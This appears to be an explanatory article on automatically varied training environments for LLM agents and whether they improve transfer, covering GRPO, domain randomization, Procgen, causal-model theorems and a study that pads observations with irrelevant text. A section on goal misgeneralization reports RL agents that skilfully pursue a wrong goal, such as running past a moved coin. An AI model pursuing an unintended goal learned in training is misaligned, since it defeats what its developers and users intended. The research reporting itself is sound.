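# Automatically generated and varied training environments for AI agents, and whether they improve transfer

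## What is environment augmentation, and how is transfer measured?

Environment augmentation means automatically varying existing training environments, or creating new ones, so that an AI agent trains on a wider range of them. An agent is a model, usually a large language model (LLM), that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, such as buying a product on a website or fixing a bug in a codebase. An environment is the program in which it acts. Developers train agents in a limited number of environments, then deploy them on websites and computer systems that differ from anything in training. Transfer is how well the training carries over to these new systems, and augmentation is meant to improve it by making training more varied.

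### How an agent learns from an environment

The training method is reinforcement learning. The agent tries something, the environment returns a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), a training program calls reset() to start an episode and step() to submit an action, and gets back an observation, a numeric reward and a flag for whether the episode is over. In a Wordle environment, the action is a five-letter guess and the observation marks which letters are right, misplaced or absent. The episode ends when the agent finds the word or uses up its six attempts.

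The household task "put a clean mug on the desk" has more steps and makes a better running example. It comes from *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reshapes the task automatically, for instance by hiding the mug in a drawer. The task takes place in a simulated home from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). The agent has to find a mug, wash it and carry it to the desk. It reads a text description of a room (an observation) and types a command such as "open drawer 1" (an action). A verifier, the code that decides whether the agent completed the task, then sets the reward to 1 or 0. One complete attempt is a rollout. The agent's policy turns the history so far into the next action; for an LLM, the policy is the model's weights.

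Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, runs the agent several times on the same task and compares these runs, called rollouts. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the advantage of rollout i as (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ), where rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant for numerical stability. Training makes the actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

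Suppose two of eight attempts at the mug task succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain consulted 18 people about the environment business for the research group Epoch AI, and several of them want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, for this reason. A fixed environment also stops being useful for training once the agent always succeeds in it.

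### What counts as a new environment

"Environment scaling" has come to mean several different things. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate them by treating an environment as a set of executable rules:

E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y)

S is the set of states the world can be in, such as a dirty mug in the sink or a clean one on the desk. A is the set of actions, including the commands or tool calls that express them. T gives the next state for each state and action. For example, washing a dirty mug makes it clean. O is the set of possible observations, and Ω is the rule that produces an observation from a state. For example, the agent can't see what is inside a closed drawer. Y contains the signals the environment returns, such as rewards, test results and a notice that the episode has ended.

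A task sits inside an environment and consists of a goal, constraints, initial conditions and a verifier. A trajectory is the record of observations, actions and signals from one attempt at a task. An agent's experience can grow through more environments, more tasks or more trajectories, and the mug task shows how these differ.

With *trajectory scaling*, the agent attempts the same mug task in the same room another thousand times, or developers collect more demonstrations of it. *Task scaling* varies the goals and starting conditions but keeps the same rules, such as asking the agent to heat a potato and put it on the countertop, or to find a mug that starts in a closed drawer. *Environment scaling* changes the rules. Washing might work only after the agent has turned on a tap, or the room description might cover only what is within arm's reach. The agent might also move to a different program,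 where it has to order a mug from an online shop. In symbols, trajectory scaling widens p(τ | E, x), the distribution of trajectories τ for a given environment E and task x; task scaling widens p(x | E); and environment scaling widens p(E).

In a position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that the first two mainly build competence under one set of rules, and that an agent learns to adapt to unfamiliar rules only by encountering many sets of rules. This argument still needs to be tested.

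The paper defines an environment's rules from the agent's side, using a kernel, K(o′, y | h, a), which is the probability that the agent next sees o′ and receives signal y, given its history h and its action a. Two programs count as different environments only if some way of acting in them would produce different records within a set number of steps. A thousand household programs that behave identically therefore count as one environment, however much their code differs. Trying every way of acting is impractical, and the paper's own comparison of environment suites uses cruder measures, such as the average number of actions and lines of code.

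The distinction between a task and an environment is unclear in practice. Hiding the mug in a drawer formally creates a new task, because only the initial conditions change, but most people would say it varies the environment, and the term environment augmentation covers it. The industry uses the terms even more loosely. Barber and Denain found that a coding environment often contains a single task, whereas one simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds. Training on 500 environments may therefore provide less variety than training on five.

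### Ways to augment

The lightest kind of augmentation changes only what the agent observes, for example by adding irrelevant objects to the description of a room. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of transfer between domains, recommends this kind of light randomization. A developer can also make larger changes, altering the rules or starting point of an existing environment but keeping its verifier to avoid writing and checking a new one.

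A language model can create a new environment by writing its program, including the data and scoring. Li and colleagues call this symbolic synthesis, and its advantage is that ordinary software tests can check the result. In what they call neural synthesis, a trained model replaces the explicit code and predicts what the agent would see after each action. Such a simulator can cover situations that nobody has programmed, but its predictions are harder to verify. A training system can also select among the environments it already has, using a rule called a curriculum, to favour those from which the agent can currently learn most. Selection creates no new environments, but it matters in GRPO because an environment gives no signal if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

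### Three distances of transfer

A test of transfer changes something between training and evaluation, and results depend heavily on what changes. The test closest to training uses *held-out instances*, which are new settings of an environment the agent has already trained in. Shridhar and colleagues provide 3,553 training tasks and an "unseen" set of 134 tasks in rooms not used in training, with different furniture and layouts. The commands and the physics stay the same.

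Agents tend to do well at this distance. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only the easier tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. Its score on the harder tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. But such tests can make an agent look more capable than it is. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the official held-out tasks in ALFWorld closely resemble the training tasks, and withholds whole groups of harder tasks instead.

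*Changed rules* keep the domain familiar but alter its tools, observations or dynamics. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) changed only the names of actions, replacing them with synonyms such as "find" for "search". An agent that typed the old name got an error. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) adds harsher cases, in which a tool keeps its name but behaves differently, or several tools merge into one. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) takes tasks that an agent has already solved at the command line, finds an assumption behind each solution, such as that a directory is writable, and breaks it without telling the agent. The task can still be solved another way.

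It is debatable whether renaming a tool creates a new environment. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) treats differently organized sets of tools as representations of the same action space. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the interface is part of the rules, so renaming a tool does change the environment. On either view, an agent that has only memorized its tools will fail when they are renamed, and a test with the original names would not reveal this.

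In *cross-domain transfer*, the farthest distance, the agent faces a different kind of environment. Xi and colleagues trained models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. Training a 3-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld raised its success there by 78.6 points, from 13.2% to 91.8%. The average gain across the other four environments was 4.9 points. Training in one environment can also make an agent worse in another, which is called negative transfer. After training in BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

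These distances rank how much of the world changes, not how much harder the test becomes. The Agentic AI Foundation relays a result from Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment built by the data company Turing. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the tasks named calendars by their exact identifiers, but about 40% of the time when the same tasks, under the same rules, described the calendars in ordinary language.

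### One label for different tests

The literature has no standard terms for these distances. The most common label is "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data, but papers use it for very different changes. Shridhar and colleagues apply it to new rooms. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies it to two types of household task left out of training, cooling an object and placing two objects, although training used the same simulated home and commands. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 58.1% and 36.0% on these tasks, well below what good scores in new rooms might suggest. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which studies models that predict whether an agent's attempt will succeed, uses the label for an entire benchmark left out of training. The predictors did no better on that benchmark than an untrained baseline. Zhang and colleagues use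 a similar term, "world-level distribution shift", for the middle distance, a change of rules.

"Unseen environment" is also ambiguous. In *MemCo* (2026), it means an environment in which the agent under test has gathered no experience, which can be a bathroom when the agent has practised in kitchens. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the same inconsistency in claims of generality, which some researchers make for handling objects in several indoor settings and others for web tasks that span travel and shopping. A ten-point gain "out of distribution" could therefore mean competence in a new kitchen or in a new line of work. To compare results, readers need to know how much each test environment differs from the ones the agent trained in.

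### Why hand-built suites fall short

The obvious alternative to augmentation is to have people build more environments, but this is expensive. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the AI industry, puts the price of a cloned website for training at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a good replica of a more complex product like Slack. Individual tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000 each. Leading AI companies can afford this (Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments), but the interviewees also described difficulty keeping quality up as the number of tasks grows, a problem that money does not easily solve.

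Even a large collection covers only part of the work people may give to agents. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. Together, the benchmarks touched 56.5% of the categories in the paper's map of work domains, a generous measure of coverage because a benchmark can touch a category with a single task. The tasks clustered in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management work is 88% digital by the paper's estimate, but it made up only 1.4% of the examples, and legal work made up 0.3%. These are public benchmarks, and AI companies' private collections may be broader. Barber and Denain report fast growth in office tasks such as filing expenses and updating customer records.

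Not every developer needs such broad transfer. Zhang, Kong and colleagues argue for more environments, but they accept that an agent deployed under stable rules may get most of the benefit from more tasks in one environment. Even for such an agent, they see a use for small-scale augmentation, in which the agent trains on close variants of that environment so that it can handle a new layout or unfamiliar content. They also accept that careful human design is often the fastest way to a good testbed.

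## Why would training in varied worlds help in a new one?

An agent trains in a limited number of environments, and many policies can earn full reward in all of them. Some of these policies respond to whatever makes an action succeed, while others respond to a pattern that happened to hold throughout training, so training may produce either kind. If developers vary the environments, some of the accidental patterns no longer hold, and policies that depend on them lose reward.

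### How variation removes a bad rule

Suppose an agent learns to shop on 100 training websites, and "Buy" is the third button on every page. The agent could learn to click the third button, or to read the labels and click "Buy". Both rules score 100% on these sites, but on a new site where "Buy" is the fifth button, only the second rule works.

If a developer moves the button on 20 of the 100 sites, the label rule still scores 100%, but the position rule falls to 80%. Under GRPO, training on the other 80 sites favours neither rule, because attempts that follow either one succeed and every advantage is zero. On the 20 altered sites, only attempts that read the label succeed, so training favours reading it. This works only if the agent reads the label at least occasionally, because the advantages are also zero when every attempt in a group fails.

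Variation in training removes only the learned rules that fail on at least one variant. If the training sites put the "Buy" button in different places but always make it green, an agent that looks for green scores 100% in training, then fails on a site where the button is blue.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) puts the argument formally for models that label images. It writes an observation as o(x, e), where x stands for the relevant properties of a scene and e for the irrelevant ones. Training minimizes the average error over independent random draws of x and e. If the correct answer does not depend on e, this pushes the model towards predictions that do not depend on e either. But the developer has to know in advance which properties are irrelevant, because randomizing a useful cue would teach the model to ignore it too.

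### How many training instances are enough?

The generalization gap is the difference between an agent's average scores on its training instances and on new ones. A simple probability calculation suggests why the gap shrinks as the number of training instances grows. Suppose a flawed rule fails on a fraction q of all websites, and the developer picks n training sites at random. The chance that the rule works on every training site is (1 − q)ⁿ. If the rule fails on 5% of all websites, it has a 36% chance of working on all the training sites when there are 20 of them, but only a 0.6% chance when there are 100.

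Training tries many rules, and a flawed one may work on every training site by luck. If each of N flawed rules fails on at least a fraction q of sites, the chance that at least one works on all n independently chosen training sites is at most N(1 − q)ⁿ. For a million rules that each fail on at least 5% of sites, about 360 training sites are enough to bring this chance below 1%.

The calculation assumes that the training sites and the new sites are independent draws from the same distribution. It also assumes a limited number of rules, but a neural network can represent far more than a million, so the calculation explains the direction of the effect better than its size. If "Buy" comes third on every site the developer could have drawn, q is zero for the position rule, and no number of training sites will eliminate that rule.

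In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured the gap in CoinRun, a simple platform game they designed for the purpose. A program generates each level from a random seed. The agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. They did the same with randomly generated mazes. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

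| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

Every agent trained for 256 million steps, however many levels it had, so the improvement came from variety rather than extra practice. The number of levels needed differed greatly between the two games, and the maze agents needed 64,000 to reach 97.7% on new mazes. The number also depended on the model. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, a small network solved 70.5% of new levels and a larger one solved 80.3%.

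Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved the score on the training levels. They attribute this to the mix of difficulties, which works as an implicit curriculum.

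In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order, as in an ordinary video game. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, it became clear that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

These tests all use held-out instances, the nearest kind of transfer. The networks were also trained from scratch, so the counts may not apply to language models, which are trained on text about shops and kitchens before they are trained as agents.

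Later work tries to generalize from fewer instances. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) takes data from one training setting and estimates what would have happened in slightly different ones, using a linear approximation of how the dynamics and rewards change. This suits environments where a small change in a parameter has a small effect, such as control problems. It would not help much with discrete changes, such as a button moving from third place to fifth.

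*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that for some families of environments, no method can find the best policy for each environment without first trying that environment out, however much training data it has. For example, two websites might look identical but need different clicks. The paper therefore aims to keep the gap from the best policy small on average across environments.

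### Making the real world one more variation

Robotics researchers used varied simulations before CoinRun, because practice on a real robot is slow and a simulator never quite matches reality. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, proposed randomizing the simulator so widely that the real world would look like another variation. They trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. Each simulated image had random lighting, a random camera position, random and deliberately unrealistic colours and patterns, and up to ten other objects on the table as distractors.

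The network's average error in locating objects was about 1.5 cm on 480 real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the most accurate detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy fell sharply when the training images used fewer than 1,000 textures.

The researchers also removed one kind of variation at a time. When they trained the network without distractors (extra objects in the scene), its error on a lone object barely changed, from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, but its error when other objects lay on the real table rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Random textures and lighting had not taught the network to ignore clutter, so training on one kind of variation gave little protection against another. Removing random image noise made almost no difference.

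The network only located objects, and ordinary planning software moved the arm. At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues applied randomization to both vision and control in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Randomization made their vision model less accurate in simulation but much more accurate on real images. Its error in judging the cube's orientation rose from 4° to 6.5° in simulation and fell from 129° to 7.8° on real images.

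Choosing by hand how much to vary each property took the team months in an earlier project, so they automated it. Automatic domain randomization gives each property of the simulator, such as friction or the size of the cube, a range of possible values. For control, each range starts as a single value measured on the real robot. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks one property at random, sets it to the lowest or highest value in its range, and draws the others at random.
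2. It measures how well the agent performs, and averages the results once it has enough for that end of the range.
3. If the average is above an upper threshold, it widens the range at that end by a fixed amount. If the average is below a lower threshold, it narrows it.

The simulated world became more varied as the agent improved. By the end of training, its gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth.

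The team first compared methods on an easier task, in which the hand turns a block to a series of target positions, up to 50 in a row. With hand-chosen ranges, the agent averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. With automatic ranges and the same training time, it averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. Each real-world average comes from ten trials. The hand-chosen ranges came from the earlier project, and nobody had retuned them since the hardware and simulator changed. That project had reported 18.8 successes with its original set-up. The comparison therefore shows that automation can replace much of the tuning, but it is weaker evidence that automation beats careful tuning.

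Real-world performance also rose as the ranges widened, from 1.4 successes to 3.2 and then 13.3. But these versions all came from a single training run, so those with wider ranges had also trained for longer. A much larger run reached 32.0 successes.

For the Rubik's cube, a separate program worked out the moves and the hand had to carry them out. A full scramble requires 43 successful moves and is as hard as solving the cube. The best agent completed one in two of ten trials using sensors inside the cube, but never did so with cameras alone.

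*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) stresses that randomization requires a lot of engineering beforehand. Developers usually start with a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it, which helps the randomized versions cover the variation found in reality. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) points out that randomly placed blocks rarely form the long walls of a maze, so an agent may train on millions of random layouts and still fail in a real maze. The paper proposes selecting environments by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own.

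### Acting without knowing which world it is

Sometimes an agent can't learn one rule that works everywhere, and it does better to find out what kind of environment it is in. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads the maps of new zoos more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would work better there, even though it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

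The map shows exactly where the otters are, but a robot that might misread it is in effect missing part of the information. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. Here, the agent cannot see which environment it is in. At the start of each episode, one environment is drawn from all those consistent with the training data, according to how probable each is, and the agent is not told which. The agent's average score in this imaginary game equals its expected score in the real test, provided that the true environment was drawn from the probability distribution assumed at the outset.

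The best policy in such a game generally needs memory, because past events are evidence about which environment the agent is in. In one experiment, an agent had to identify the clothing in an image, and lost a point for each wrong guess until it got the answer right. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that repeated the same wrong guess indefinitely. It had learned the right answer to every training image, so it had never needed a second guess.

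Suppose the agent is 80% sure of one label and 20% sure of another. If it tries the likelier label first and then the other, it makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. Without memory, its best strategy is to guess at random, choosing the likelier label two-thirds of the time, which averages 0.8 wrong guesses. If it always repeats its first choice, it never finishes a fifth of the images.

Variety has a second benefit. With enough different environments, no fixed routine works in all of them, so training rewards an agent with memory for learning how to adapt. Zhang and colleagues argue for varying the rules for this reason.

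The robot hand provides some evidence. Akkaya and colleagues gave its policy a memory but did not explicitly train it to identify the physics of each simulation. Across 10,000 simulated trials, the average time to flip the cube fell by about 1.6 seconds during a trial, to roughly 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the hand slowed down and then sped up again. They could also predict from the memory's contents whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with accuracy that rose from close to chance at the start of a trial to more than 80% later.

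Ghosh and colleagues also show that a better training method can partly make up for a lack of variety. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 Procgen levels, penalized disagreement between them, and combined them so as to keep any action that at least one policy favoured. On new levels, the combination clearly beat standard training in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 mazes to train on, standard training made the agent worse at new mazes than it was before training, when it moved at random. The combined policies avoided this decline.

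The theory does not cover environments that had zero probability under the initial assumptions. If the agent's designers never allowed for buttons that move, even the best policy for the imaginary game may fail when a button moves.

### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, conclude that an agent that already copes with many changes must have learned a causal model, meaning a record of which things in the environment influence which others, and how strongly.

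The first theorem concerns a perfect agent, one that makes the best decision after any *local intervention* or random mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes one variable directly, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. For almost all decision problems of the type the paper considers, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its payoff.

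The proof is based on what the agent would do under different mixtures of interventions. Suppose clicking the left button is best under intervention A, and clicking the right button is best under intervention B. If B is applied with some probability and A otherwise, the best choice switches from left to right at some point as that probability rises from 0 to 1. At that point both choices have the same expected reward, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. Enough of these equations determine the whole model.

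A second theorem extends the result to imperfect agents. If the agent's regret never exceeds a small amount δ, its decisions yield an approximate causal model whose error grows in proportion to δ. Conversely, a third theorem shows that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

This supports the case for variety, because an agent that counts buttons has no model of why a click leads to a purchase. But the theorems rest on demanding assumptions:

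- The agent's decision must not affect the environment on the way to the payoff. A single click that is scored immediately fits this description. A household task in which the agent opens a drawer and then takes out a mug does not, and nor do most of the tasks that developers train agents for. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, but these theorems do not cover them.
- The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including hidden ones. If it copes with fewer, Richens and Everitt expect its causal knowledge to be less complete.
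- The changes affect the environment and not the goal. Adding entirely new variables also falls outside the theory.

The theorems assume that the agent is told which change has occurred. Their conclusion also applies to agents that aren't told, since an agent that copes with a change without being told would also cope if told.

The theorems also don't imply that training in varied environments will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. If the option labeled "Buy" is always third, the agent cannot learn from the data whether the label or the position matters.

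### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

CoinRun's levels differed in layout, obstacles and appearance, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still avoided monsters and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

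Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, and distinguish it from a loss of capability, where the agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly. It can happen only if training is varied enough to teach robust skills but never separates the intended goal from some other goal. The wrong kind of variety can therefore produce an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal.

The researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable to find out what the agent was pursuing. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, through the wall. In a related test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which gave no indication of whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

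In CoinRun, a small amount of the right variation helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin at varying positions in only the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

Agents needed more variation in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agents kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large. None of the theories above predicts how much variation a given environment needs.

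Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected the moved coin in 59.1% of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the paper suggests that the first agent may simply have been better at avoiding obstacles.

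Developers can place coins at random once they know that the coin's position is the problem. More recent work tries to find such problems automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training levels by regret makes the failure less likely, because an agent with the wrong goal has high regret exactly in the levels where the two goals conflict.

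## Can small changes to what an agent observes make it more robust?

Changing only what an agent observes takes the least work of any kind of augmentation, because the task, rules and verifier stay the same. Tobin and colleagues did this with images by putting extra objects on a simulated table. In text environments, a developer can similarly mention objects irrelevant to the task, reword a tool's description, or return an error where the agent expects a result.

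Agents cope badly with small changes to what they observe. *AgentPerturb* (2026) corrupted the information that agents received in two benchmarks, and performance fell consistently. Where the corruption entered mattered more than its type, and agents often passed on altered information without noticing anything wrong. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) points out that most research on noise only measures its effects. One exception, *AgentRobustBench* (2026), combines a test of tool use under disturbance with a training recipe based on domain randomization. Researchers at Meta and at Nanjing University have also changed how agents are trained, and published enough detail to show where it helped.

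### Which environment to train in

Xi and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning methods for agents are tested on tasks like those used in training. Meta's study, *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, instead examines which environment a developer should train in when nobody knows where the agent will be used. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in one environment at a time and tested it in others. The four environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and SciWorld. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in a small grid, and SciWorld is a simulated laboratory with tasks such as testing whether an unknown substance conducts electricity.

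At first, the model solved only 3.1% of SciWorld tasks, which gave reinforcement learning too few successes to learn from. The researchers therefore made a second starting model by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded attempts. Most of the recordings were expert attempts at SciWorld, and the rest were the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop, including the failed ones. Fine-tuning raised the SciWorld score to 18.0%. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning from both models, but left SciWorld out of the original model's runs.

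To compare training environments, they ranked the trained agents in each environment that was new to them, then added up each agent's ranks. A low total means an agent did well compared with the others. In WebShop, for example, the warmed-up agents trained in SciWorld, Sokoban and ALFWorld scored 35.8%, 34.0% and 30.5%, and ranked first, second and third. Agents within half a point of each other shared a rank.

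| Training environment | Rank total, warmed-up model | Rank total, both models | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 3 | – | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 5 | 7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 6 | 10 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 8 | 10 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The last two columns show the properties that correlated with the ranking. The researchers measured the amount of information in a state by its average length in characters. They measured planning complexity by the average number of steps the warmed-up model took over 128 attempts, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum. SciWorld and Sokoban are high on both measures. WebShop has long pages but needs little planning, and ALFWorld has short descriptions.

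More realistic training environments did not consistently rank higher. An agent trained on Sokoban's abstract grid scored 13.0% in SciWorld, against 10.0% for one trained in ALFWorld's simulated homes. The researchers trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long to check whether the best training environments were just those in which the agent had learned, and so changed, the least. This roughly doubled its gain in Sokoban, from about 36 points to 68, but the agent still ranked ahead of those trained in WebShop and ALFWorld.

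Four environments are very few for a correlation, especially one with two explanatory properties, and the researchers call the evidence indicative. The ranking also depends on which model the agents were trained from. Among agents trained from the original model, ALFWorld tied with Sokoban for first place, so its poor total comes entirely from the warmed-up runs.

The two measures are also rough. The Sokoban puzzle printed in the paper has 26 objects, which take about 400 characters to list, so the figure of 3,114 characters seems to include the fixed instructions and rules. A failed attempt counts as 50 steps, so an environment looks more complex if the model is bad at it.

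A rank total also doesn't show whether training helped. In this study, "better transfer" mostly means a smaller drop in performance. The warmed-up model scored 38.3% in WebShop before any reinforcement learning, and all three agents ranked there scored lower afterward. In SciWorld, the Sokoban agent fell from 18.0% before training to 13.0% after it.

### Adding irrelevant text

A correlation can't show that longer states cause better transfer, so the researchers made the states longer and trained again. They left planning complexity alone, because changing it would have meant changing the tasks. The procedure in ALFWorld works like this:

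1. The simulator produces its normal description of the room.
2. A program picks an object from a fixed list, gives it a number that no object of the same type in the room already has, and adds a trivial detail, such as that it is dusty or tipped over.
3. It writes a sentence about the object and inserts it at a random point in the description, repeating this until it has added the chosen volume of text.
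4. The agent reads the longer description and chooses an action. The simulator applies that action to the original room, and the verifier scores the result as usual.

For the mug task, an observation might change as follows, with the added sentences in italics:

> Before: You are in the middle of a room. You see a cabinet 1, a desk 1, a drawer 1 and a sinkbasin 1.
>
> After: You are in the middle of a room. *You notice a thermos 1 that looks greasy.* You see a cabinet 1, a desk 1, a drawer 1 and a sinkbasin 1. *Near the sink, there is a tray 1 that is tipped over.*

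The real additions were much longer. In ALFWorld, the researchers added 200 or 300 tokens (word fragments) to each observation, or about 16 or 25 sentences. They added advertisements, washing instructions and products marked as unsuitable to WebShop pages. In Sokoban, they added a list of objects outside the grid, such as a pile of rubble.

Too little text made no noticeable difference in other environments, and too much made the training tasks hard to learn. The researchers suggest increasing the amount of text until success in the training environment drops significantly. Doing so requires no access to the environments where the agent will be used. They also found it useful to alter only some of the rollouts, altering half when training the warmed-up model but all when training the original one.

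The added text can mislead the agent. The list of household objects includes mugs, and the published steps do not exclude the object that the task asks for, so an agent looking for a mug might read about one that it can't pick up. In Sokoban and on some WebShop pages, the added lines are instead too easy to identify as irrelevant, because they label an object as unreachable or a product as impossible to select. An agent may learn to skip lines with these labels rather than work out what matters.

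### A smaller loss, rarely a gain

The table gives success rates in environments the agent did not train in. Each cell shows the score before reinforcement learning, after ordinary training, and after training with the added text.

| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ALFWorld | – | 34.4 → 15.2 → 23.8 | 12.5 → 14.0 → 11.2 | – |
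| Original | WebShop | 25.8 → 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.5 → 12.8 → 11.0 | – |
| Original | Sokoban | 25.8 → 20.5 → 21.2 | 34.4 → 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – |
| Warmed-up | ALFWorld | – | 38.3 → 30.5 → 30.3 | 14.1 → 9.8 → 11.0 | 18.0 → 10.0 → 12.5 |
| Warmed-up | WebShop | 21.9 → 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 14.1 → 9.0 → 11.8 | 18.0 → 13.8 → 15.5 |
| Warmed-up | Sokoban | 21.9 → 20.0 → 20.8 | 38.3 → 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 18.0 → 13.0 → 13.0 |

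Training with the added text produced higher scores than ordinary training in 11 of the 15 comparisons, the same score in one and lower scores in three. In the training environments themselves, it lowered scores by at most four points. That drop was in ALFWorld, where the warmed-up model still gained 56.6 points from training.

But in 14 of the 15 cells, the agent trained with added text did worse than the same model before any reinforcement learning. The exception is the warmed-up model trained in WebShop, which rose from 21.9% to 25.8% in ALFWorld. In unfamiliar environments, the original model's average score fell from 24.2% to 14.7% after ordinary training, and to 18.3% after training with the added text. The warmed-up model's average fell from 22.5% to 17.5%, or to 19.7% with the added text. The added text therefore recovered about two-fifths of the loss from ordinary training.

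Two of the three drops were in Sokoban, and in both the original model went from slightly above its untrained score to slightly below it. These differences are too small to rely on. All eight untrained scores correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 128 attempts. If that was the sample size, a score of 12.5% has a margin of error of nearly six points, and no Sokoban score changed by more than three points when the researchers added text. The gains of seven to ten points in WebShop and ALFWorld are more convincing.

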